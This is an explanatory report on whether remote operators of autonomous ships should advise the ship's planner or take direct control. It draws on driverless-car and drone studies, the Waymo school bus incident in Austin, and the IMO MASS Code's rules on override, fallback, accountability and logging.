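The software would first need to recheck the paths against current traffic before accepting a choice. It would also need a way to look beyond the forward view. The display would have to mark which path the ferry is following and which are only available, because some participants couldn't tell whether the ferry was acting or suggesting.

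The operator should also be able to correct the model's interpretation of the scene. If a diver's flag was left on a buoy after the divers went home, choosing another path gets the ferry past the buoy once, but the model may make the same mistake at the next alert. Once the operator confirmed a correction such as "no divers here", the ferry could return to its normal plan.

### When the link fails

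If the data link fails, no advice can reach the ship and the fallback manoeuvre may have to last much longer. Jeans (2026), in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*, reported that a global Starlink outage in August 2025 left uncrewed US Navy vessels bobbing off California. According to Futurism's *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing*, the outage affected two dozen vessels for nearly an hour. At half a metre per second, a ship would drift 1.8 kilometres in an hour, which may be acceptable off an open coast but not in a canal.

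An outage can also affect every ship in a fleet at once. If six ships reconnect at the same time and each needs three minutes of the operator's attention, the last one waits 15 minutes. Its waiting behaviour therefore has to remain safe after the link returns.

Semantic Lookout would help little in an outage because the researchers ran its models over the internet. If the ship can't reach the model, it holds position, even if that isn't the best choice. Christensen and colleagues suggest smaller models that could run on board or in the remote operations centre. Only a model on board would still work after the ship loses its connection.

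Other designs do keep the necessary software on board. *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a vessel that people normally control from shore, with onboard AI taking full control only when communications fail. The AI therefore has the most responsibility when nobody can correct it. A ship that steers itself every day and takes advice at least has a record of how well it steers.

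*Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (2025) proposes a second, simpler controller that watches the main one. If the main controller stops sending data on time or gives a dangerous order, the backup cuts the main controller's power, takes the ship to the nearest safe point and messages the control station. Simple software is easier to check, but the backup still has to recognise a dangerous order. If, like the main controller, it assumes that the kayak will keep going, it will let the ship hold its course.

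Continuing as planned has its own risks. *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (2025) gives the example of an automated port that loses contact with its supervisors. If the port stops docking ships, it causes congestion and wastes fuel, but if it keeps to the schedule, it may fail to respond to worsening weather or a ship with an emergency. The paper suggests having the software flag decisions it made with incomplete data so that a person can check them after the connection returns. For ships, these flags would also help the operator decide which vessel to look at first.

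The operator can prepare for an outage. Brettin and colleagues describe a method from road research in which the remote driver always keeps clear the path the car would follow while braking if the link failed. An autonomous ship could apply the same idea to advice. Before accepting a new waypoint, its planner would check that the ship could wait safely at every point along the new track. This would limit where the operator can send the ship, but it would prevent otherwise good advice from leaving the ship stranded somewhere unsafe. It would also fit the IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which calls for predefined fallback states.

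### Will better models make advice unnecessary?

These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not show what newer models can do. Even among these, scores for the diver's flag ranged from 0.07 to 0.62, and GPT-5 did better when it had longer to reason. A newer model may well recognise the flag reliably within a few seconds. The operator would then not need to point it out, and human advice about what the camera shows would become less useful.

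Better models would still make unacceptable choices in rare cases. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 alerts a month, and a better model reduces the number of unacceptable choices from 320 to 10. The ships are much safer, but the operator has to find 10 bad choices among 1,000. After approving hundreds of good ones, the operator may approve the bad ones too. This is an example of Bainbridge's irony about the most successful automation.

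The camera also can't capture some information. The operator may know from a radio call that a dredger is about to move, or from the harbour office that a swimming race starts at noon. A better vision-language model can't get that from an image, although other software could supply some of it directly.

Even if a model accurately predicts that leaving the marked channel would save ten minutes at a small risk of running aground, somebody still has to decide whether the ship may take that risk. An operator who has less information than the ship may make a worse decision than the ship would. As models improve, operators will probably spend less time correcting what the ship perceives and more time setting limits and priorities, which they can often do before the ship has to wait for an answer.

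## Does advice work better than taking control?

An operator who gives advice still has to notice and understand a problem, but the ship keeps steering. This avoids the poor handling that followed many takeovers in the car and ferry experiments, and it makes a slow connection matter less. The ship also keeps avoiding the traffic it has detected while the operator studies the camera picture.

Advice also frees the operator sooner. Suppose each of six ships needs help once an hour, and a takeover occupies the operator for four minutes but advice takes only 30 seconds. With takeovers, the other five ships occupy the operator for 20 minutes of every hour, so when the sixth needs help, there is a one-in-three chance that the operator is busy. With advice, the chance is one in 24.

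### What advice leaves unsolved

Giving advice instead of taking control doesn't help an operator who has misunderstood the situation, and people who join late often misunderstand it. *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Frizell and Weir, 2024), which discusses warships, makes a point similar to Bainbridge's, that people have to step in when the situation is hardest and they are out of practice. It adds that a backup system that tries to fix the problem first can make this worse, because if it fails, the person steps in even later.

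Frizell and Weir conclude that designers should ideally either leave people in control or build automation that needs no rescue. A ship that takes advice does neither, so their argument counts against advice as well as takeovers. However, they reason from human-factors principles and report no experiment.

Advice also adds a risk of its own, because the planner may act confidently on a wrong answer or misuse a right one. Let u be the probability that the operator misunderstands the situation, m the probability that the planner misuses good advice, and s the probability that an operator who understands the situation still steers badly. The chance of a good outcome is then

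(1 − u)(1 − m) with advice, and (1 − u)(1 − s) with direct control.

If u is the same in both cases, advice works better than direct control whenever m is smaller than s. With invented values of 10% for u, 5% for m and 20% for s, advice succeeds about 86% of the time and direct control 72%. But if the planner cannot use the advice, m is 100%, and even clumsy steering works better.

In practice, u may differ between advising and steering. An adviser needs to understand less, but someone who is steering keeps watching and may notice a mistake in time to correct it.

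A ship trial could measure these probabilities by giving the same encounters to operators who advise and operators who steer, but none of those described so far did this. The available comparisons come from cars, and the best evidence on advising a planner comes from simulated drones.

### How road specialists rated the options

Brecht and colleagues found few earlier experiments comparing forms of remote help for cars. All of them used direct control as the baseline, and only one tested a form of advice. In that experiment, operators who corrected the car's perception had a lower mental load than those who drove it remotely. In a separate study, done in a simulator, operators drew a path for the car to follow exactly. Drawing a path was less affected by network delay than direct control but took longer.

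To fill the gap, Brecht and colleagues showed their eight specialists recordings of a car stopped in five different scenes. The specialists ranked six forms of remote help for each scene. The table leaves out the drawn path, which came fifth or last in every scene. A rank of 1 is best, and some ranks are tied.

| Why the car had stopped | Direct control | Shared control | Waypoints | Choice of proposed paths | Corrected perception |
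|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False obstacle in a one-way street | 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unmapped roadworks | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Badly parked car at a junction | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Parked car beside a solid centre line | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Left turn through a gap in traffic | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The specialists preferred advice when the problem wasn't changing and they could see all of it. They preferred remote driving for the left turn, where gaps in traffic open and close, and half of them thought correcting the car's perception couldn't get it through that scene. Brecht and colleagues conclude that remote driving suits problems that change quickly, involve negotiating with other road users, or would take several rounds of advice.

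Many encounters at sea fit that description, which is a serious point against advice for ships. But the ship in the kayak example differs from the car at the junction, which had failed to find a way through moving traffic. The ship can plan around moving craft and lacks only a correct prediction of the kayak's movement. Brecht and colleagues mention that designers could extend perception modification to predicted movements, which would let the operator correct that prediction.

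Averaged over the scenes, the three forms of advice ranked better than the three forms of remote driving on mental demand, network problems and the risk created by an operator's mistake. Direct control ranked first for controllability, Brecht and colleagues' term for how well the operator can judge how critical the situation is and respond. The specialists pointed out that an operator generally can't change advice after sending it.

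Shared control came first in the overall vote because it works in the widest range of situations, but it came last for the false obstacle. This is probably because a car that overrides unsafe commands will also override a command to drive through something that isn't there.

These rankings are informed opinions. The workshop did not measure how fast or safely anyone solved the five scenes, so its results can suggest where advice should work but not how often it does.

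### Forty-three cars per assistant

Staff at Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, advise its cars remotely every day. In February 2026 Waymo told US Senator Ed Markey that its staff had never driven its taxis remotely on American roads, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Some staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles per hour to get out of a traffic lane, but Waymo said this had happened only in training.

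The Verge's *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral* reports that Waymo's remote assistants, whom the company calls agents, give advice only when the car's software requests it. Their tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Waymo put the network delay at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, and The Verge quotes the company calling this insignificant. A car at 30 miles per hour covers more than 3 metres in 250 milliseconds, so the delay would matter to a remote driver, but it hardly matters to someone answering a question about a stationary car.

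According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. These agents include the team that responds to crashes. The cars provide more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 for each hour an agent works. Even if the agents were never idle, they could spend an average of less than two minutes on each ride.

No company could supervise cars at that ratio if people had to drive them for long. But the figures are weak evidence about safety, because they don't include how often the cars ask for help or how often the answer is right. TechYes' *Robotaxi remote assistance markey investigation waymo tesla* (2026) reports that the companies Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, which he called a "stunning lack of transparency". Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas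 Remote Drivers* that what matters is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. That seems right, and it applies equally to a ship and its operator.

Tesla has kept direct control as a last resort. TechYes reports that Tesla's remote staff occasionally drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. Tesla says this lets them move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. Researchers could in principle compare advice with direct control using incidents at Tesla and Waymo, but only if both companies published how each incident ended.

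A Waymo agent can serve 43 cars. The cars request help and can usually stop until it comes, so agents can take requests from a queue. A ship often can't wait safely for help, so Waymo's ratio isn't evidence that one operator could look after 43 ships.

### The school bus in Austin

In January 2026, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas, after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals. In March, the US National Transportation Safety Board published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

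1. At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January, the bus stopped to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out.
2. The Waymo car, which had nobody in it, was coming the other way on the same undivided road. It was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car contacted remote assistance with the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
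4. Another car passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No".
5. The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody crashed.

The car was behaving correctly before it received the advice, and it would have obeyed the law if it had received no answer and stayed where it was. Mistakes like this make a false reassurance more dangerous than a false warning.

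The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and its account does not explain why the agent answered "No". The wording may have contributed, because it combined two questions. "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The same problem could arise if a ship's operator had to answer whether an object is "a buoy with no divers nearby". Separate questions would be clearer, and a "can't tell" button would let the operator avoid guessing.

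All seven companies that answered questions from Senator Markey's office (2026), including Waymo, claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but the office says the Austin case casts doubt on this. Reuters also reports that Waymo's cars can reject suggestions from remote staff.

Both statements could be true, each of a different kind of advice. A car can check a suggested path against the obstacles it has detected, but when it asks a question because it is unsure, it has much less to check the answer against.

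It can still take its own evidence into account. Let p be the probability, before the answer, that the bus's signals are active, and e the probability that an agent answers wrongly. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active after all is

pe / (pe + (1 − p)(1 − e)).

Suppose agents are wrong 2% of the time, and one answers "No" when asked whether the signals are active. If the software's earlier estimate was p = 50%, the probability that they are active falls to 2%. If its estimate was 90%, the probability falls only to about 16%, which is far too high to drive past children. A second agent's "No" would lower it to about 0.4%, but only if the agents' mistakes were independent, and two people looking at the same unclear picture may well make the same mistake.

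The same calculation applies when an operator tells a ship that what it detected as a diver's flag is only a buoy. The ship should become less cautious, to a degree that depends on how strong its own evidence was. If it treats every answer as certain, it relies too much on the operator, just as an operator who approves every manoeuvre relies too much on the planner.

Direct control might have prevented the mistake. A remote driver who believed the signals were off would also have started moving, but would have kept watching the road and might have noticed the stop arms before reaching the bus. An agent who answers a question may already be looking at another car. Requiring a ship's operator to keep watching until the ship has passed the object would give some of the same protection, but would take up some of the time that advice was supposed to save.

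The Austin case involves one answer out of an unknown total, so it doesn't show how often advice fails. It also doesn't explain the other cases in which Waymo cars passed school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Waymo said a software fault had contributed to incidents in which its cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then kept going. Waymo had updated the software on 17 November, before the January case. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that the NTSB is investigating another case, from 25 March.

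Advice has also worked as intended after an accident. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, the car braked to a stop by itself. A remote agent called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The agent's help could not have arrived in time to prevent the collision.

### When drone operators improved the plan

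Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied advice to a planner in a simulation where one person supervised three drones and an uncrewed boat. The craft had to find moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones. The operator chose goals, for instance by marking an area to search, but could not steer the craft. The planner decided which craft would go and by what route.

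Cummings, How and colleagues, in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, compared nine operators who worked with the planner with one who accepted every plan and never added a search area. The nine changed about 30% of the planner's proposals. On average, their craft found over 20% and up to 50% more targets, depending on how often the planner prompted them to consider a new plan. They also searched up to 30% more of the area.

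The likely reason is that the planner looked only four waypoints ahead when it searched, because the computation grows quickly with the length of a route. An operator could see that a distant corner was still unsearched and send a craft there.

Operators made no measurable difference to how well the craft tracked targets. The planner already tracked them 79% to 99% of the time, and tracking involves rapid calculations that people can't do. Operators also made no measurable difference to the number of hostile targets destroyed, because destroying a target followed fixed rules once an operator had identified it.

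This pattern probably carries over to ships. An operator who warns that a kayak may turn back adds information the planner lacks. Changing a 20-degree turn to 22 degrees without new information only redoes the planner's calculation.

The gain of up to 50% comes from only nine of the 31 participants, those who followed the instruction to consider the planner's proposals when prompted. Cummings and colleagues excluded the other 22, who performed significantly worse. The figure therefore shows how much good advisers can improve on an uncorrected planner, but not how much an average operator would add or whether advising works better than steering.

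### When intervening too often hurt

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) report in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* that the uncooperative operators, who ignored the planner's prompts and imposed rapid changes of plan, increased their own workload and made the group of craft less effective. Frequent prompts also raised workload and lowered performance.

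Overload does not seem to be the whole explanation. The nine cooperative operators were busy for only 44% of the time on average, well below the 70% at which earlier studies found that performance drops. Yet they and the operator who accepted everything covered less of the area when prompts came every 30 seconds than when they came every 120. Cummings and colleagues suggest that the craft searched mainly when they had no other tasks, and that less frequent replanning left more time for searching. Frequent changes of plan can therefore reduce the area searched even when the operator has no trouble keeping up.

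On a ship they would also confuse other crews, so the planner shouldn't ask for advice every time it recalculates.

One obvious remedy is to let operators choose how often the planner prompts them, and most used this option when they had it. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Real-time Replanning of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that the starting rate significantly influenced the rates operators chose. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* reports that operators favoured particular intervals whatever the starting rate. Operators may have preferred rates and still be drawn towards the default, so a remote operations centre should choose its default carefully.

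### More confidence without better results

How the operator can change the planner's goals also matters. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues divided 30 people into three groups using the same simulation. One group could not change the planner's priorities. The second could select one of five priorities at a time, such as covering more area or saving fuel, and the third could select any combination of the five.

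The groups did not differ significantly in overall performance. After receiving new information, people who could combine priorities redesignated targets more accurately than those who could not change the priorities. They also answered some messages faster, which suggests they had attention to spare. Clare and colleagues take this as a sign of better situation awareness.

People who could select only one priority changed it about 28 times in 20 minutes, compared with 12 times in the group that could combine priorities. When told to find targets quickly, they found more in the first five minutes than the other groups did. But three of them destroyed targets when the rules forbade it, which nobody in the other groups did. Clare and colleagues think the frequent changes probably made such mistakes more likely, although they can't rule out poor training or design.

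For a ship, this is a reason to let operators set several priorities at once. If they could select only one, such as "keep away from small craft" or "stay in deep water", they would have to switch back and forth and might leave the wrong one selected.

The group that could combine priorities also rated its performance and confidence highest, although its overall results were no better. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues in which people gave the highest ratings to the planning tool that let them adjust the priorities most. But the tool that didn't let them adjust the priorities at all produced the best plans, as measured by mission time and the value of the targets. That experiment had only six participants, and they may have cared about risks that the score left out. Still, if a centre asks its operators whether advice works, their answers may be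 more favourable than its records justify.

Some participants also found the planner hard to influence. One wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things". An operator who has to enter false priorities to get a sensible manoeuvre is not really advising the planner, and might do better to take control.

These were short simulated missions, and the 30 participants were mostly students with about 45 minutes of training. The craft had no collision regulations to follow and no other crews to negotiate with. The results are more useful for deciding what to let an operator change than for predicting collisions.

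### Trying advice first

Since neither approach is better in every case, an operator could try advice first and take control if it fails. Brecht and colleagues recommend something similar for cars, with shared control for cases that the two recommended forms of advice can't solve. On a moving ship this works only if

t<sub>advise</sub> + t<sub>check</sub> + t<sub>takeover</sub> < T,

where t<sub>check</sub> is the time it takes to see whether the ship has responded properly and T is the time budget.

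Suppose that advising takes 30 seconds, checking takes 20 and taking over takes 60, for a total of 110 seconds. In the earlier example of two ships closing at 20 knots, the operator has 180 seconds, which is enough time to try advice first. With the ferry and the kayak, the operator has only 36 seconds and has to choose between advising and taking over. The takeover might take less than 60 seconds because the operator already understands the situation, but probably not so much less that there is time for both.

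A failed attempt at advice can therefore be worse than an immediate takeover. The ship should report at once if it can't use the advice, and the operator should take the controls if rephrasing the advice hasn't worked within a fixed time.

### Failures that advice can't cure

Some failures leave no time to choose between advising and taking control, or make the choice irrelevant. The table compares what each approach can do when there is enough time to act.

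| Failure | Advice | Direct control |
|---|---|---|
| The planner detects an obstacle that isn't there | Works if the operator is right | Works if the system lets the operator override the detection |
| The planner mispredicts another craft | Works if the software has an input for it | Works if the operator can steer well enough |
| The planner can't represent the hazard | Works only through a substitute, such as a no-go area | Works |
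| The planner has crashed | Does not work | Works if the controls bypass the planner |
| The rudder is jammed | Does not work | Does not free the rudder, though the engines may help |
| The data link is down | Does not work | Does not work |
| The operator has misread the scene | Makes things worse | Makes things worse, unless the operator notices while steering |

Brecht and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,629 cases in which automated driving disengaged in cars in California between December 2020 and November 2021. Steering, braking and other actuator faults caused 137 of them and general software faults caused 135, together about a tenth of the total. They consider that a remote operator could not have solved either kind. Object detection and path planning, where advice can help most, accounted for just over half. Ships will have a different mix of faults, and a ship with a jammed rudder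 may need an anchor, a tug or an engineer on board.

The clearest reason to keep direct control is that the planner may be unable to represent a hazard. For example, a planner with no category for a tow might detect a tug and the barge it is pulling on a 300-metre wire as two separate vessels with a gap between them. An operator who can only advise the planner can do no more than mark the gap as a no-go area. But at 3 metres per second, the tug and barge move 180 metres in a minute, so the marked area soon covers the wrong water and the planner may again route the ship across the wire. With direct control, the operator can steer behind the barge even if the software doesn't recognise the tow.

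## Who decides, and who answers for the outcome?

Under international rules, people are also expected to be able to take direct control of an autonomous ship. The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted these rules, called the MASS Code, in May 2026. Every ship under the Code has a master who is responsible for it, even if the master works ashore. The Code does not settle who is to blame when an operator gives good advice and the ship fails to follow it.

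### A voluntary code

The MASS Code applies to cargo ships, so it would not cover a passenger ferry like the one in the NTNU experiment. Its provisions describe what ships, companies and governments "should" do, and governments can depart from them. According to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* (2026), the IMO expects to adopt a binding version by 1 July 2030 and for it to enter into force on 1 January 2032.

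Until then, the IMO plans a trial period called the experience-building phase. The committee has not yet set the terms of this phase. It is due to work on them at its next session, scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026).

Under the adopted text of the MASS Code, each function of the ship is either autonomous or remotely operated, with or without people on board, and this can change during the voyage. The text does not use the IMO's four degrees of autonomy, although *IMO Adopts MASS Code* (Morgan, 2026) describes the Code as covering all four.

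Advice does not clearly belong to either category. The Code defines control as "purposeful action on or in a process, to meet specified objectives". Read literally, that includes telling a ship that a kayak may turn. But the Code's software principles list the ability to "provide timely input and direction" separately from the ability to take over control. They also call for feedback and confirmation where necessary, which would cover a read-back of the operator's advice. These principles are a better basis for an advice channel than the definition of control. Designers would still be wise to use the concept of operations, the document that describes what the ship does and what people do, to state how they classify advice.

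### Can advice replace the override?

Under the Code, overriding a system means taking over control of it. People should be able to override an autonomous navigation system from any location where they can control navigation. The override control should be simple to operate and independent of the system it overrides, and it should let them take control immediately.

An advice channel can't meet the condition of independence, because advice works only through the planner. A stop button also fails this condition if its signal passes through the planner. A ship can therefore have an advice channel in addition to an override, but not instead of one.

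For ships that navigate autonomously, the Code's navigation chapter rules out counting advice as a way of intervening. A designer might otherwise make that claim based on the Code's general principles, under which operators should be able to "intervene and/or override the system, if required". However, the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, can agree to waive a chapter depending on the ship's functions. While the Code is voluntary, a government could also accept less than it requires.

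The 2024 draft that Christensen and colleagues quoted required that people be able to override the automation at all times. The adopted rule on override omits "at all times", but a separate provision is at least as demanding. Under that provision, operators are expected always to be "able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". Judging by the NTNU takeovers, few operators could do that, and an operator with six ships can hardly be prepared to take over all of them.

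The Code partly allows for slow responses. Under it, operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation before they assume responsibility, though it doesn't specify how many seconds that means. Given the NTNU results, a company would find it hard to defend a design that routinely alerts operators 20 seconds before a collision. The provision covers "direct or supervisory control", so it seems to protect an operator who advises as well as one who steers.

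### Fallback states

The Code uses "fallback state" much as the ISO vocabulary does, for a ship that can't stay within its operational envelope. The designers have to assess the risks of that state in advance and make it possible to test how the ship enters and leaves it. The ship should also notify its operators. One faulty system doesn't have to trigger a fallback state if the ship as a whole can still operate within its envelope.

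A fallback state is therefore different from the cautious manoeuvre a ship may make after an alert while it waits for the operator. A ship that slows for an unfamiliar flag may still be well within its envelope. The kayak would not trigger a fallback state.

Designers must define the ship's response beforehand, so the operator has little room to improvise once it begins. If they want the operator to have the option of choosing a different waiting place, they should make that choice part of the response and test it.

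In *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, published by IMarEST, a professional body for marine engineers, Liam Talbot calls fallback "possibly the most complex part of the Code". Engineers still have to decide which conditions mark the boundary, how a ship can detect that it is getting close, and what evidence would show that the fallback is safe. Talbot expects this to be harder for a harbour tug among crewed vessels than for a coastal survey vessel. That is plausible, because the tug's limits depend on what other people do as well as on wind and visibility.

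### Which advice changes the voyage plan?

The adopted Code also keeps the 2024 draft's requirement for approval. Under the Code, the navigation system should not be able to use or modify a voyage plan until the master has approved it and verified that it is correct.

But the ship does not need approval for every turn. It follows the route within "predefined limits of allowable deviation" and alerts the master if it has to depart from the plan. It should also act in good time to avoid collisions, in line with the collision regulations. The most sensible reading is that a new plan needs the master's approval, while a turn to avoid a collision needs at most an alert, because it often can't wait for an answer.

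The Code does not define what counts as modifying the plan. The table below uses one possible test, counting an input as a modification if it moves the intended route outside the limits the master has approved.

| Advice | Does it change the voyage plan? | Who can decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct what the ship perceives or predicts | No | The operator |
| Raise the minimum distance from other craft | Normally not | The operator |
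| Add a no-go area | Only if the route has to move outside its limits | The operator, or the master if the route moves |
| Change priorities | Not for one encounter, but possibly if the planner then picks another route | The operator, or the master if the route moves |
| Set a waypoint or choose a manoeuvre | Only if it leads outside the limits or stays in the plan afterwards | The operator, or the master if either applies |
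| Veto a manoeuvre | No, because the existing plan stands | The operator |
| Change the port of destination | Yes | The master |

In the kayak case, the 20-degree turn to port takes the ship about 215 metres off its track by the time it passes the kayak. If the master has approved a limit of 250 metres on either side, the operator can give the warning and the ship can respond without involving anyone else. If the limit is 150 metres, the ship must also alert the master, but it should still turn.

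The limits therefore determine how much advice an operator can give alone. Wide limits save time when the master is busy or in another room, but they let a planner make larger mistakes. A master could set them wide in open water and narrow beside a reef. Approving all changes in advance would probably not satisfy the Code, because the master can't verify a route that nobody has proposed yet.

### The master and the remote operations centre

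Under the Code, the master is always responsible for the ship's safe operation, even when the ship steers itself. The master can work ashore when nobody is aboard but should otherwise be on the ship. Several people can serve as master during a voyage, but only one at a time, and each needs enough time to understand the situation before taking command. The Code doesn't limit how many ships one person can be master of.

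The operator who gives the advice may not be the person who answers for the outcome. Similarly, on a conventional ship, the captain answers for the ship even while asleep, when an officer keeps watch. But the officer has usually been following the traffic for some time, while an operator may have opened the ship's screen only seconds ago.

A remote operations centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates, issued by the flag state or an organisation that the flag state recognises. An attached record lists the performance of the centre's data connection and any restrictions on the centre. The centre also needs a minimum staffing document for each ship, and every flag state involved must approve the centre's overall plan for keeping watch.

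This paperwork could prevent companies from gradually giving each operator more ships. In the Code's example, a centre approved to control one ship adds a second, and the assumptions behind its approval may need to be reviewed. Remote operators also need qualifications at least equal to seafarers' qualifications, plus training in remote operation. The gamers in the NTNU experiment would not qualify, even though they did as well as the navigators.

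Adding a button marked "may turn" could require an additional survey if the change might affect the software's compatibility, security or stability. Under the Code, the test plan should also cover "incorrect and unexpected inputs and input sequences and timing". For an operator's advice, these could include marking the wrong kayak, marking the right one too late, or sending two conflicting instructions. Such tests can show that the software handles bad advice safely, but they can't show that operators will advise it well.

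### The vessel traffic service

A vessel traffic service may know more about a channel than either the ship or its operator. It can follow all the traffic on radar, listen to the radio and find out which vessels are about to leave their berths. Its authority depends on national law, and in many places it may only inform and advise. Where it can give instructions, it usually specifies a result, such as waiting north of a buoy, and leaves the course and engine orders to the ship. Such an instruction is much like a binding limit given to a planner, and crews have long worked this way.

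The Code classes a vessel traffic service as a third party, which deals with the ship but takes no part in operating it. The remote operations centre should be able to exchange information and commands with third parties. In practice, somebody at the centre would usually receive the message and enter it into the ship's system. Suppose the service learns that twenty kayakers will cross the channel at noon. If it tells the operator at 11:50, the operator can draw a no-go area well before the ship arrives, but if the operator is busy with another ship until 12:05, the warning comes too late.

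Sending the message straight to the planner would avoid that delay. But under the Code, nobody should be able to control a ship from several locations at once, and the Code defines control so broadly that a message the planner acts on might count. One compromise would be to treat these messages like an operator's corrections. The ship would act at once on a report of swimmers, but wait for the operator to confirm a report that a channel is clear. The master would still have to approve a new route.

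This would also make responsibility easier to trace. If the service gives a correct warning and the operator ignores it, the service has done its job. If the service reports swimmers in the wrong bay, an operator who passes on the report may have had no reason to doubt it. A service that is only allowed to advise cannot reasonably be blamed for failing to stop a ship, even if it predicted the collision.

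### Blame without control

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone", in a 2019 article of that name, for the unfair blame that worried practitioners in the Boundaries of Autonomy trials. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, despite having had little control over the system, and so protect the technology's reputation. One of her cases is the Air France crash that Porathe also cites.

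Advice could make this problem worse. If the ship carries out a manoeuvre unless the operator objects, an operator who was busy with another ship may appear to have approved it. Rejected advice is an even harder case. Suppose the operator marks the kayak as likely to turn, but the planner rejects the advice because the software has just relisted the kayak as a new object. If the ship then hits the kayak, a crude record would show that the operator knew about the danger and failed to take control.

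*Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, by Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), separates the meanings of "responsible", which helps with such cases. Its example is an invented fatal collision between a crewless ship in autonomous mode and a conventional crewed vessel. The table applies several of these meanings to the kayak case.

| Kind of responsibility | What it depends on | In the kayak case |
|---|---|---|
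| Causal | Whose acts or omissions contributed | The designers of the tracking software, the operator who did not take over, and the paddler who turned |
| Role | Whose job it was | The operator for watching the ship, the master for its safe operation, the company for staffing |
| Legal liability | Who has to pay or face a penalty | Depends on the applicable law, and may include the shipowner |
| Moral | Who deserves blame | Those who could reasonably have known better and acted differently |

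The master's responsibility under the MASS Code belongs mainly in the second row. This responsibility does not prove the master deserves blame, and other law will largely determine who pays. The NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* notes that the committee that adopted the Code is a technical body concerned mainly with navigation and safety.

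There is still a good case for making one person accountable. Morgan thinks the Code deals with accountability directly by keeping a designated master who must be genuinely able to intervene. Rescue services and other ships then know whom to contact, and nobody can delay a decision by arguing that it belongs to someone else. A master who must answer for the ship also has a strong reason to refuse to sail with too few operators.

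These are convincing reasons for putting one person in command, but not for making that person take the blame. Naming one person can make it too easy to end an investigation early. Morgan also calls the ability to intervene "a hard condition", which is too strong for a voluntary code and for an operator with 20 seconds to act. The Code also extends accountability beyond the master. Organisations that develop, deploy or operate the software should have their own accountability mechanisms, and investigators should be able to trace the software back to them.

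It would be fairer to judge an operator by whether other competent operators would have prevented the accident. Investigators could replay the encounter in a simulator for 20 trained operators, with the same screens, alerts and other ships to supervise. If 18 also hit the kayak, the main fault lies in the design or the staffing. If 18 avoid it, the operator has more to answer for. By this test, it would make no sense to blame the NTNU participants who had three ferries to supervise, 20 seconds and no request, since they all failed.

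The comparison would probably be too harsh on the operator, because people in a simulator expect something to go wrong. But an operator who had three minutes, a clear picture of the situation and a working override, and who ignored repeated alerts, had real control and should answer for not using it.

### What to log for each piece of advice

An investigator needs a good record to apply any such test. The Code calls for logs detailed enough to reconstruct the ship's operation, including remote operations and automated decisions. Ships and centres should keep the data for at least 30 days and give them to investigators on request. The centre should also store what it sends and receives in a tamper-proof form. There is no specific list of what to record about advice, but each piece of advice would need at least the following.

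| What to record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Who gave the advice, in what role, and who was master | Whether that person had the authority to give it |
| When the ship took the pictures the operator was using, and when the advice was sent, received and applied | Whether the operator, the connection or the software was slow |
| What was on the operator's screen, including alerts | What the operator could have known |
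| The exact input and the ship's read-back | Whether the software misinterpreted the advice |
| The plan before and after, with the predictions behind each | Whether the advice changed anything |
| Whether the planner accepted, altered or declined the advice, why, and when the operator saw this | Whether the operator had a chance to respond |
| Any approval by the master, and when the advice expired | Whether the advice was valid at the time |
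| What else the operator was handling | Whether the workload was reasonable |
| What the ship did next and how close it came | Whether the outcome matched the advice |

If the operator doesn't answer a proposal, the log should record "no response", not "accepted".

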